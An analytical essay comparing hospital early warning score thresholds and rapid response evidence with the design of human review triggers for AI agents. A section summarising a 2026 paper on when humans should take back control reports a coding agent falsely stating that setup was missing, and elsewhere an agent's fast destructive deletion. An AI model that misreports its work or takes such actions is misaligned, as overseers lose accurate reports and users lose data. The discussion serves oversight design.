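Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by luck in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. Their hospital in Birmingham recorded NEWS2 for nine months while its alarms still used an older score, so staff were not called just because a patient's NEWS2 total reached 5. When the score being studied already triggers the alarms, researchers have to correct the figures statistically, as in *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a 2025 preprint covering 2.16 million admissions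 in Denmark. These corrections usually give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, and they can only account for recorded differences.

The problem is worse for AI agents in one respect, because a correct pause prevents the harm completely and so leaves the same record as a needless one. But unlike a hospital, a developer can let a copy of the agent continue in a sealed test environment and see what it does.

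### What a review costs and what an error costs

Error rates alone can't settle where the threshold belongs. Suppose an agent proposes an action that is right with probability $p$. A human review costs $c$, and a wrong action that goes ahead costs $C$. Letting the action run has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. If the reviewer always catches the mistake, asking costs $c$ whatever the action turns out to be. It is therefore worth asking when

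$$(1-p)\,C > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{C}.$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a human review, the agent should stop for a review whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. If an error costs no more than a review, the agent should never stop for one.

If $C$ is the 30-hour PocketOS outage and $c$ is a two-minute review, counting only one person's lost time, then $C$ is 900 times $c$ and the threshold is 99.9%. Hardly anyone could be that sure about an unfamiliar deletion, so for this kind of action the rule effectively means always asking. No single threshold can suit both such deletions and clearing a temporary folder.

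Real reviewers miss some mistakes. If a reviewer catches only a share $r$ of them, the condition becomes $1-p > c/(rC)$. With $r$ at 60% and an error still weighted as heavily as 20 reviews, the threshold falls from 95% to about 92%. The agent should consult a less reliable reviewer less often because each review takes the same effort but catches fewer mistakes. The rule also requires the estimated probability of error to match the actual error rate, whether the estimate comes from past records or from the model's stated confidence.

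NEWS2 produces a score rather than a probability, but the Birmingham data show how patients with each score fared. Pankhurst and colleagues report that at a threshold of 5, staff would review 52 patients for each one who died or went to intensive care within a day. That is an average over everyone who scores 5 or above, including those who are plainly very ill. The choice between a threshold of 5 and 6 depends on the patients who score exactly 5. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the published results gives the figures for each score.

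| First score of the day | Scores recorded | Followed by an event within 24 hours | Reviews per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 12,691 | 50 | 254 |
| Exactly 5 | 6,541 | 52 | 126 |
| Exactly 6 | 3,428 | 63 | 54 |
| Exactly 7 | 1,729 | 48 | 36 |

So a threshold of 5 makes sense if missing an event is between 126 and 254 times as bad as a needless review, assuming a review always averts the event. If reviews avert only one event in four, the lower figure rises to about 500. A hospital that adopts the threshold accepts such a ratio, even though nobody at the College seems to have chosen one.

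Pankhurst and colleagues say that no one can yet calculate the best threshold, because there is little evidence on how many lives the reviews save and no consistent account of what they cost. They estimate that, at one hour per review and at most one review per patient per day, a threshold of 7 needs 0.9 full-time clinicians for every 100 patients and a threshold of 5 needs 2.6. Those clinicians would otherwise be examining patients for other reasons. At a threshold of 5, the day's first score came before only 46% of the events, so the ordinary routes to a doctor are still very important.

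The same reasoning lets us compare scores by their practical value. A true alarm saves $C-c$ and a false one wastes $c$, so if $C$ is 20 times $c$, 19 false alarms cancel out one true one. *Net benefit* is the number of true alarms minus $c/(C-c)$ times the number of false ones. In the Danish preprint, a machine-learning model with access to laboratory results and medical histories beat NEWS on this measure by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. Dropping blood pressure and temperature from NEWS lost at most 1.7, and would save about three minutes each time.

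The apparent conflict between that finding and eCART's good results at Yale partly reflects how bad an error is assumed to be relative to a review. At the moderate threshold, eCART set off about 270 fewer false alarms than NEWS per 10,000 scores, for about the same number of catches. Avoiding those false alarms is worth about 14 extra catches if missing an error is as bad as 20 reviews, but fewer than 1.5 if it is as bad as 200. A better model is therefore worth most where reviews are a large burden relative to the harm from errors. The studies also predicted different things, since the Danish one counted only deaths.

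### Rare events

Dangerous actions are rare in most agent runs, which makes a trigger's alarms less reliable than people tend to expect. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2 of them dangerous, and a trigger goes off on 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of the 998 harmless ones. On average, it catches 1.8 dangerous actions and produces about 50 false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 actions | Share that are real |
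|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 52 | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | about 7 | 27% |

Raising the sensitivity barely helps. If a trigger caught every dangerous action but still flagged 5% of safe ones, 96% of its alarms would be false.

These numbers are close to what happens on a ward. In Birmingham, an event followed 0.22% of the first scores of the day and 1.9% of the alarms at a threshold of 5. At Yale, an event followed 9.5% of NEWS alarms at the same threshold. The scores performed similarly in both places. They caught 46% of events in Birmingham and 52% at Yale, and raised no alarm for about 95% of the readings that no event followed. More of the Yale alarms were real because events were about five times as common in the Yale data. One reason is that Pankhurst and colleagues left out of the Birmingham data patients whom doctors had decided not to resuscitate, and most of the deaths were in that group.

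So a low share of real alarms doesn't prove that a trigger is bad or useless. At 3.5%, a supervisor answers about 29 alarms for each dangerous action caught. That isn't worth the time if missing one is only as bad as doing 20 reviews. If missing one is as bad as doing 900, the trigger is well worth it in theory, provided the supervisor reads the 29th alarm as carefully as the first.

Repeated checks increase the workload because each one is another chance to cross the threshold. In Birmingham, 5.3% of patients scored 5 or more on their first reading of the day, but 12.3% did so on at least one reading that day. At Yale, 31.8% of patients reached 5 at some point in their stay. If a trigger on an agent has a 0.5% false-alarm rate per tool call, and those alarms are independent, a harmless run of 200 calls has a 63% chance of at least one interruption.

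A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous actions. It is often better to apply the trigger to fewer actions. If both dangerous actions are among the agent's 50 deletions, a trigger that looks only at deletions, with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as before, gives about four alarms, and 43% of them are real. NEWS was instead extended to more patients. Its designers tested it on acute admissions, where serious events are fairly common, and the health service in England then required NEWS2 for all adults in acute hospitals. The best threshold is different again in ambulance care. Across four studies reviewed in *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality*, the best NEWS2 cut-off for predicting death within two days ranged from 7 to 10.

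### When the threshold should move

The right threshold can also change during a single stay or a single run, and NEWS2 allows for this in a limited way. Patients with one form of chronic respiratory failure normally have low oxygen levels, so a saturation of 90% scores 0 for them on a separate scale, rather than the usual 3. The Royal College of Physicians added this scale out of concern that the original score could encourage staff to give these patients too much oxygen. A competent clinician, not just any nurse, has to choose the scale and record the choice in the notes. Under the College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance*, the reviewing clinician should also write down, after any escalation, an individual score at which staff should call again.

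*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of a human takeover from an agent as an optimal control problem. It starts from the idea that mistakes cluster. In one coding session from the paper, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown it the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen the code for it. A false statement like that stays in the text the model receives and can mislead it again.

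They describe the rate of incidents with a Hawkes process, a model in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. In its simplest form the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i),$$

where $\mu$ is a background rate, $t_i$ are the times of past incidents, and $\phi$ is a boost that fades as an incident recedes into the past. They fitted models with and without the boost to logs of coding agents, and tested them on 78 other sessions containing 52 incidents. The version with memory predicted the timing better. It also did better on a separate benchmark of 950 agent runs. The evidence is thin, since there were few incidents and the labels were provisional. Hard tasks might also produce clusters without any mistake causing the next. For setting a threshold that hardly matters, because a recent mistake is a warning sign either way.

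In the earlier example, suppose that after a failure the share of dangerous actions rises from 2 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. The trigger with the 5% false-alarm rate is now right 27% of the time instead of 3.5%. If preventing an error is worth 20 reviews, the same alarm wasn't worth answering before the failure but is well worth answering now. The supervisor's limit is still a 5% chance of danger, but a weaker signal is now enough to reach it.

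Yan and colleagues' model penalizes the supervisor for human time, each handover and instability in the project. The supervisor chooses how urgently to take control or give it back. A learned policy took control more urgently after incidents and gave it back more readily after quiet spells. It scored better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. These results come from a simulation in which Yan and colleagues assumed that checking reduces later incidents and that the supervisor sees each incident immediately.

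How the policy responds to costs is probably more useful than its exact scores. When the AI started in charge, the human was in control 46% of the time in the standard case. That share fell to 0.9% when incidents set off others half as strongly, and rose to 74% when they did so 1.5 times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human time from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the human's share from 76% to 14%, and incidents increased. A higher charge for each handover made the policy keep whoever started in control for longer.

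The supervisor in this model controls only the rate of switching, so even an urgent takeover comes after a random delay. That is adequate for deciding how closely to watch the next hour of a coding session, but it would not have stopped a nine-second deletion. Yan and colleagues do not model the emergency stop.

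## Do patients fare better when the criteria are fixed?

A well-set threshold triggers an alarm at a sensible moment, but whether the patient lives depends on how people respond, which varies widely between hospitals.

### Deaths after a complication

In *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery* (1992), Silber and colleagues studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, who had gallbladder or prostate surgery. They counted deaths and complications, and called the death rate among patients with complications *failure to rescue*. They reported that complications depended mainly on the patient, whereas failure to rescue depended more on the hospital.

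Death rates varied widely between hospitals among 84,730 people who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. In the fifth of hospitals with the highest death rates, 6.9% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the fifth with the lowest. Major complications were nearly as common in the low-mortality hospitals (16.2%) as in the high-mortality ones (18.2%). But 21.4% of patients with a major complication died in the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5% in the low-mortality ones.

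For every 1,000 patients, about 39 died after a major complication at the worst hospitals and about 20 at the best. If the worst hospitals had cut complications to the best hospitals' rate, about 35 would still have died. If they had instead matched the best hospitals at rescuing patients, about 23 would have died.

*Failure to Rescue* (Tokareva and Romano, 2025) divides a rescue into recognising the problem, relaying it to someone who can help, and reacting in time. A weakness at one stage limits what a hospital gains by improving another. Suppose ward staff detect 80% of deteriorating patients and call the team for half of those, and the team saves 40% of the patients it sees. The hospital saves 16% of deteriorating patients. If staff detected every deteriorating patient, that would rise to only 20%, but if they instead called for 80% of the patients they already detect, it would rise to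 about 26%. Fixed criteria can help staff detect deterioration and can oblige them to call, but a good response also takes skilled people with enough time.

### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the first randomised trial of rapid response teams across several hospitals, carried out in Australia. The investigators assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual, with a team only for cardiac arrests. Staff in the 12 hospitals spent four months learning the criteria for calling the team. Most were extreme values of a single sign, such as more than 36 breaths a minute or a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call for a patient who met none of these but seriously worried them, so the trial tested fixed triggers together with the discretion to call without one.

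Over the next six months, the two groups compared as follows.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | With the team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome (any of the three events below) | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but chance could easily explain every difference in outcomes.

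One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff called the team for only 30%. For many other patients, staff recorded little warning. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson, 2016) reports that staff had noted a calling criterion more than 15 minutes before 30% of cardiac arrests, 51% of unplanned intensive-care admissions and 50% of unexpected deaths.

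Multiplying the two figures for intensive care suggests that the team could have acted early in about 15% of unplanned admissions. Even if it had prevented half of those, unplanned admissions would have fallen by less than 8%. The actual difference was about 10%, and the trial was too small to distinguish that from chance. MERIT is therefore weak evidence that early calls don't help, and better evidence that announcing a rule and training people for four months doesn't get them to follow it.

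The choice of main outcome also made a benefit harder to see. Four-fifths of the events in the usual-care hospitals included an unplanned intensive-care admission, but a rapid response team should often move a patient to intensive care. A team that prevented a death by doing so would still have added an event to its hospital's count.

*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2008) reanalyses the MERIT data, comparing hospitals by the share of emergency calls made early, before an arrest or death. For each 10% increase in that share, there were 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. There was no such relationship for intensive-care admissions or for the combined outcome.

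This result is less persuasive than it looks, because the definition of an early call partly guarantees it. Suppose a hospital has 100 emergency calls, of which 20 are for arrests and the other 80 are early. If ten of those arrests don't happen, for reasons unrelated to the team, the hospital has 90 calls and 89% of them are early. The share of early calls has risen as arrests fell, even though nobody called any sooner.

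### What changed when hospitals adopted NEWS

During MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined. If one of the 12 hospitals had compared only its own figures before and after it introduced the team, it might have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway.

Most of the evidence on early warning scores has this weakness. In *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies that compared care with and without the scores. Seventeen were before-and-after studies with no comparison group, and many of those compared different seasons, such as January to June with July to December. Across the 11 studies with usable figures, the pooled odds of death were about a fifth lower with the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). Scott and colleagues rate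 the certainty of this evidence as low.

The review's further analyses give more reason for doubt. The reduction appears only in the before-and-after studies. Without results available only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.07, which is consistent with no effect. The only randomised trial in the review, which covered 69,656 patients in Belgium, showed no difference in deaths. Nurses in the trial had four hours of training in the score and in a standard way of reporting concerns.

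The largest study in the review covered 13 million patients in England and gave an odds ratio of almost exactly 1 for NEWS. The comparison hospitals used other early warning scores, so this is good evidence that the national score saved no more lives than the local ones it replaced. The study doesn't show how either compares with having no score.

No study in the review reported harm from the scores. Deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package than where they introduced the score alone. These packages often included a set protocol for calling a rapid response team. Scott and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if the main difficulty is getting people to act on the score.

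### When the criteria are met and nobody calls

Hospital researchers call the part of a rapid response system that detects a deteriorating patient and calls the team the *afferent limb*. It fails when a patient meets the calling criteria but staff call the team late or not at all. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies, nine of which measured such failures. They occurred in 21.4% to 57% of patients recorded as meeting the criteria, with delays of 15 minutes to 24 hours.

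Part of that range comes from how researchers count failures. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found failures in 22.1% of 285 team calls at a Portuguese hospital, but it left out patients for whom nobody ever called. A failure also requires a recorded criterion, so a ward that takes no observations would have no failures to count. In one Finnish-led study in Difonzo's review, wards with automated monitoring had adequate vital-sign records for 96% of patients, compared with 74% on ordinary wards. Afferent limb failure was also more common on the monitored wards, at 81% against 53%, because better monitoring gave staff more warnings to miss.

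When staff don't call, it is often because nobody has measured the sign that would have triggered the call. In most of the studies that checked, staff recorded the breathing rate only 14% to 17% of the time, although an extreme breathing rate scores 3 points on NEWS2 by itself. Nurses also miscalculate scores. In one study that Difonzo reviewed, they calculated NEWS wrongly for 18.9% of patients, and errors were more frequent at higher scores, where they matter most.

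Hierarchy accounts for many of the remaining delays. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 75.9% said they would alert the responsible doctor before calling the team. In another survey, 62% of nurses named the doctor covering the ward as the major barrier. Only 15.4% of the Canadian nurses mentioned fear of criticism. People may under-report fear, but these answers suggest that the habit of going through the patient's own doctor delays more calls than fear of criticism does.

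Confidence also causes delays. When researchers asked staff at one set of hospitals why they had not called, 51.8% said they believed the situation was under control. In another study, doctors delayed 29.2% of their calls and nurses 17.6%. Junior nurses' fear of consultants can't explain why doctors delayed more often. Doctors may be more inclined to think they can manage the patient themselves, in which case training them to recognise the criteria would do little good.

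Another problem is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms stop responding to them. Scott and colleagues' review includes an American study by Bedoya and colleagues of 85,322 patients, in which hospital software alerted the patient's nurse whenever NEWS reached 7. The combined rate of deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions did not clearly change at either of the two hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that nurses found the alerts excessive and largely ignored the score.

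Patients whose calls come late die more often. In one study in Difonzo's review, 61.8% of patients with late calls died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of those with prompt calls. In another, 34.7% died in hospital, compared with 21.2%. A later analysis of MERIT found that 30.2% of calls were delayed and that those patients had 1.79 times the odds of death. The death rates in the Portuguese data were 54.0% for late calls and 50.5% for prompt ones, but that difference could easily be chance.

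Delay may not have caused all of these extra deaths. Staff may hold back from calling the team for someone they expect to die, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much of the excess comes from late decisions about end-of-life care. Many of these studies also begin with patients whom the team eventually saw or who had a serious event, so they leave out most cases in which a nurse decided not to call and the patient recovered. An AI developer who reviewed only the agent runs that ended in damage would similarly overestimate the harm from ignoring an alarm.

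### Sending the alarm to someone else

If the problem is that ward staff don't call for help, software could make the call. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues for this on the grounds that the failures all occur where individual bedside staff must raise the alarm. It contrasts this with high-reliability industries, which build in redundancy so that one missed step does not make the whole system fail.

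Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested automated alerts in two ways. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients*, an algorithm paged the nurse manager on the ward, and patients did no better. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), Kollef and colleagues instead had the algorithm alert the rapid response team for some of the 571 patients and raise an alarm that nobody saw for the rest. Transfers to intensive care were almost identical, at 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without, and so were deaths, but patients in the alert group went home about a day sooner.

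The trial had only 571 patients, too few to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from about half to about 1.8 times those of the other group. The commentary *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* discusses a study that added similar alerts to an existing rapid response system. The alerts had a positive predictive value of 15.2% for one outcome and 10.4% for another, and the commentary concludes that they took up time and resources without a benefit to justify it.

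Some before-and-after studies report better results. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs directly to the team. Deaths fell from 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263). Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a wireless network that sent vital signs and scores to the team, replacing hand-calculated scores and calls from nurses. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days.

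Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, put a nurse between the algorithm and the hospital staff. Its model recalculates each patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory tests and medical history. If the chance of deterioration within 12 hours reaches 8%, an alert goes to a nurse working remotely and does not go to staff on the ward. The remote nurse reviews the patient's records and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurse then checks that the staff complete the remaining steps.

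Escobar compared patients who reached the threshold at 19 hospitals before and after each one switched the system on, between 2016 and 2019. After adjustment for severity of illness and for trends over time, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the system was running. He estimates that it prevented 520 deaths a year.

The hospitals did not adopt the system in a fully random order, and Escobar found no change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate. He therefore can't rule out that a general change in hospital culture was the cause. One of his results counts somewhat against that explanation. Among patients who never reached the threshold, the adjusted risk of death barely changed, at 0.97 times its earlier level. A general improvement in care should have helped them too, unless it was mostly in the care of very sick people.

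In Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues tested sepsis alerts on 60,055 patients in the SCREEN trial. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes the design. Software raised an alarm when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. All the wards began with the alarms hidden, then switched to visible alarms group by group in random order.

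About the same share of patients died with visible alarms as with hidden ones, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alarms. The adjustment matters so much because the data for visible alarms came mostly from later months, during the Covid pandemic. On wards with visible alarms, 11.8% of patients had Covid on admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with hidden alarms. Correcting for this difference is reasonable, but the whole benefit depends on the correction being right.

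In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged the alarm for 73% of the patients who triggered one, but only 14% of those patients had a lactate test, one of the recommended blood tests, within 12 hours, compared with 10% on wards where the alarm was hidden. Doctors gave more intravenous fluids and more new antibiotics when they could see the alarm. Wards with visible alarms also had more resuscitation calls, more patients who newly needed dialysis or similar treatment, and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on. If the alarms caused any of this, a false alarm can harm a patient as well as take up a few minutes of a nurse's time.

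Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises the most recent of these studies, which covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in the RWJBarnabas Health group in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which had the lowest share of real alarms of the six scores that Edelson and colleagues compared at Yale. During testing, the group adjusted the alerts because they were oversensitive, and chose to send them to the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Software then notified the team directly when a patient reached the top risk category. After this change, the risk-adjusted odds of death among high-risk patients fell by 18%.

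If that result is right, a mediocre score with a well-organised response can save many lives. But it is another before-and-after comparison, and the high-risk group was defined by the score itself. If training led nurses to record more observations, patients who were less ill may have entered the group and lowered its death rate. The researchers credit the combination of staff education, greater awareness and automatic notification. One of them, O'Mahony, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm."

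| | Who received the alert | Comparison | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes-Jewish | Rapid response team | Randomised trial | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| SCREEN | Ward nurses and doctors | Wards switched at randomly chosen dates | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, who contacted the team | Hospitals switched at different dates, mostly not random | 15.8% | 20.4% |
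| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Before and after | 18.6% | 23.1% |

(The SCREEN figures cover everyone on the wards, while the others cover only patients at high risk.)

The unadjusted differences are largest in the studies with the weakest designs, which is a reason to discount them. They also don't show who should receive the alerts, since alerting a response team made no visible difference in St Louis but was associated with a large one in New Jersey.

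### Does automatic calling remove the problem?

Automatic calling removes the need for a nurse to phone the team, along with the fear of a reprimand and the need to go through the ward doctor. But someone must still decide whether each alarm deserves a response. With automatic notification at RWJBarnabas, the share of high-risk hospital stays in which the team was activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so most high-risk patients still never had a full team response. The decisions about when to respond may have been sensible, but they were still discretionary, and responders now made them instead of ward staff.

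The responders now also risk alarm fatigue. Kaiser Permanente protected them by choosing a threshold at which the model catches only 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or ten a day in a hospital with 350. Only 8% of hospital stays in the study reached the threshold, whereas almost a third of patients at Yale reached a NEWS of 5. The response nurses also had no patients of their own and were on duty day and night. Escobar warns that many hospitals could not afford this arrangement, which Kaiser Permanente shares across 21 hospitals.

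Duke University's health system limits alerts in another way. According to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, the health system's software updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, sends a page if the risk is above the threshold, and then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. This spares staff repeated alarms about someone they have just examined, but if they misjudge the patient the first time, the software won't page them again until the six hours are up.

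Automatic calling therefore seems to move the problem to people who may be better placed to deal with it, depending on how many alarms they get and what else they have to do. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice about who should get the alert. A permission prompt usually goes to the person who started the run, who wants the task finished and is often busy with other work, like a ward nurse with a full set of patients. Kaiser Permanente's system would correspond to a separate reviewer who has no stake in the task, gets few alarms and has the authority to follow up each one. That arrangement looks promising from the hospital studies, but none of them compared it with alerting the ward in the same hospitals.

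### A trigger against no trigger

Nearly all of this evidence compares having a trigger with not having one, rather than with good judgment. In the hospitals and periods without the new systems, staff used their judgment while busy, with no extra training and sometimes with no team to call until a patient's heart had stopped. The hospitals with triggers usually got the team and the training along with the criteria, so if their patients did better, any of the three could be the reason.

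The trigger systems also relied on judgment. MERIT counted calls from worried staff together with calls for a breathing rate above 36, and at Kaiser Permanente two nurses and a doctor reviewed each case the algorithm flagged. Even the signal can come from judgment, as in a trial described by NEJM Journal Watch that computed risk from nurses' record-keeping.

None of the trials above isolated the effect of fixed criteria. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups of wards the same team, training and number of nurses. One group would have to call the team at set values, and the other would be told only to call whenever a patient worried them.

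## Is clinicians' judgment better than the score, or better added to it?

The nearest thing to that trial took place in Denmark. Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, compared ordinary NEWS with the Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS), a version whose score nurses could adjust. Every ward kept a score, so the trial tested the effect of letting nurses change it rather than comparing judgment with a rule.

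### A score that nurses can change

Under I-EWS, a nurse measures the usual signs and the software adds up the usual points. The nurse then decides whether the total suits the patient, and can take off up to 4 points or add up to 6. The adjusted total goes into the same escalation protocol as before. On the British ladder, a nurse could bring a patient from 7 down to 3, which replaces an emergency call with the nurse's own decision. A nurse could also raise a patient with almost normal readings from 1 to 7, which summons the emergency team.

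The investigators randomly assigned eight hospitals to start with either I-EWS or NEWS, and the hospitals swapped after six and a half months. The results cover 90,964 patients who stayed longer than a day. Within 30 days, 4.6% of the I-EWS patients and 4.3% of the NEWS patients died. Nielsen and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.22 percentage points, or about two extra deaths per 1,000 patients with I-EWS, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more.

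The trial tested *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The margin was 0.5 points, or five extra deaths per 1,000. The interval ends at 4.8, so I-EWS narrowly passed. This makes a harm larger than the margin unlikely, but it doesn't show that the two scores are equally safe. The best estimate is still a small harm, and the interval barely includes zero.

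The investigators had hoped that I-EWS would save work, but nurses took 3.10 sets of readings per patient per day instead of 3.14. For 1,000 patients, that is about 40 fewer sets a day out of more than 3,100. This saving is too small to justify even a small risk of extra deaths.

The two methods in this trial were more alike than they sound, and methods that hardly differ will usually pass a non-inferiority test if the trial is big enough. According to the trial's protocol, *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment* (Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues, 2020), doctors at the NEWS hospitals could already set acceptable values for individual patients, and the software then corrected the scores. So the trial compared letting nurses adjust the total score with letting doctors adjust the limits.

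The protocol also describes a two-week pilot on eight wards. Nurses left 78% of the 4,585 scores unchanged, lowered 876 and raised 116, so they lowered scores more than seven times as often as they raised them.

That may bear on the trial's most worrying result, that surgical patients died more often under I-EWS. Nielsen and colleagues advise caution with these patients. The result could be due to chance. The protocol lists 17 subgroups, and with 17 independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 58%. But a fast pulse or a mild fever after an operation is easy to put down to the surgery, so a nurse might most easily explain away a real warning on a surgical ward.

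### What nurses did with the freedom

For *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* (2022), Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues observed 32 nurses on 15 Danish wards for 180 hours while the trial was running. On a surgical ward, one nurse raised a patient's score as a quick way to tell colleagues and the doctor that she was worried. On another ward, the protocol required a call to the doctor, but a nurse took off 2 points because the patient's illness was chronic, and didn't call. She was pleased to have the option because she thought many of those calls wasted time.

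Some wards never adjusted scores. An orthopaedic surgery nurse explained that if he lowered a score and the patient got worse before the next check, he would be responsible, whereas if he had left it alone, he would at least have followed the protocol.

So some wards with I-EWS were in effect using plain NEWS, while nurses with plain NEWS were using judgment anyway. One emergency nurse knew that she did not always follow the escalation protocol, because doing so did not always make sense. On a neurology ward where several patients had high scores, a nurse said that the staff were used to emergencies and not nervous about them. Some wards took readings at fixed hours whatever the protocol required, and many nurses checked a patient more often than required when something bothered them. Neither arm of the trial was a clean test of its scoring system, and this probably made their results more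 similar.

A low score can also make a nurse's concern sound less serious to a doctor. For *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 45 nurses at six Danish hospitals. A surgical nurse with one year's experience said that when she called a doctor about an unstable patient, the doctor asked for the score, and a 2 did not sound as dangerous as a 6. Under I-EWS, she could have raised the 2 to an 8.

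Several nurses in the focus groups said that learning to judge a patient by look and touch takes years. But I-EWS let all nursing staff adjust scores, except on a few wards that required a doctor's opinion or the agreement of two experienced nurses. Of the 32 nurses in the fieldwork, 21 had less than five years' experience.

Busy nurses also left the measuring to students or healthcare assistants, routinely so on some wards. This matters because taking the readings brings a nurse to the bedside. During the fieldwork, a nurse taking a patient's blood pressure asked how he was and learned that he had slept badly and was in pain. Langkjaer and colleagues point out that before NEWS, nobody necessarily saw each patient at fixed intervals. A fixed schedule can therefore support judgment, but only if it sends an experienced person to look. Likewise, fixed checkpoints in an AI agent's run would be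 of little use if the supervisor read only a summary.

### Judgment at the emergency department door

None of this shows how accurate nurses are without a score. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses' triage decisions with five early warning scores on 361,927 adult visits to a hospital in Rome between 2015 and 2024. On arrival, a specially certified triage nurse gave each patient an urgency code, which the researchers grouped into three categories: emergency, urgent and non-urgent. The researchers calculated the scores from the vital signs on arrival. They then checked how well each method predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened to 4,238 patients (1.17%).

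The main measure was the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who had such an event as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. The nurses' categories reached 0.872 and the best score, the VitalPAC Early Warning Score (ViEWS), reached 0.875, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The nurses did better than the other four scores, which included NEWS and NEWS2.

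This measure averages over every possible threshold, but an emergency department has to act on one or two. The nurses look better at particular thresholds.

| Who counts as high risk | Events caught | False alarms among patients without an event | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse chose "emergency" | 59.5% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 36.3% | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| ViEWS of 6 or more | 59.7% | 6.0% | 10.6% |
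| Nurse chose "emergency" or "urgent" | 90.2% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| NEWS of 2 or more | 88.6% | 35.6% | 2.9% |

The nurses' emergency category caught 60% of events, while NEWS with a threshold of 7 caught 36% at about the same rate of false alarms. ViEWS caught as many events as the nurses' category but raised about 70% more false alarms.

The nurses still put 417 of the 4,238 patients in the non-urgent category, and 163 of those died within a day. The nurses predicted admission to intensive care more accurately than any of the scores, but predicted death less accurately than every score except the Modified Early Warning Score. The scores are weak at detecting conditions that leave the vital signs nearly normal at first. Bonadia and colleagues cite another study in which half of the emergency patients who needed time-critical treatment never reached the standard NEWS2 threshold.

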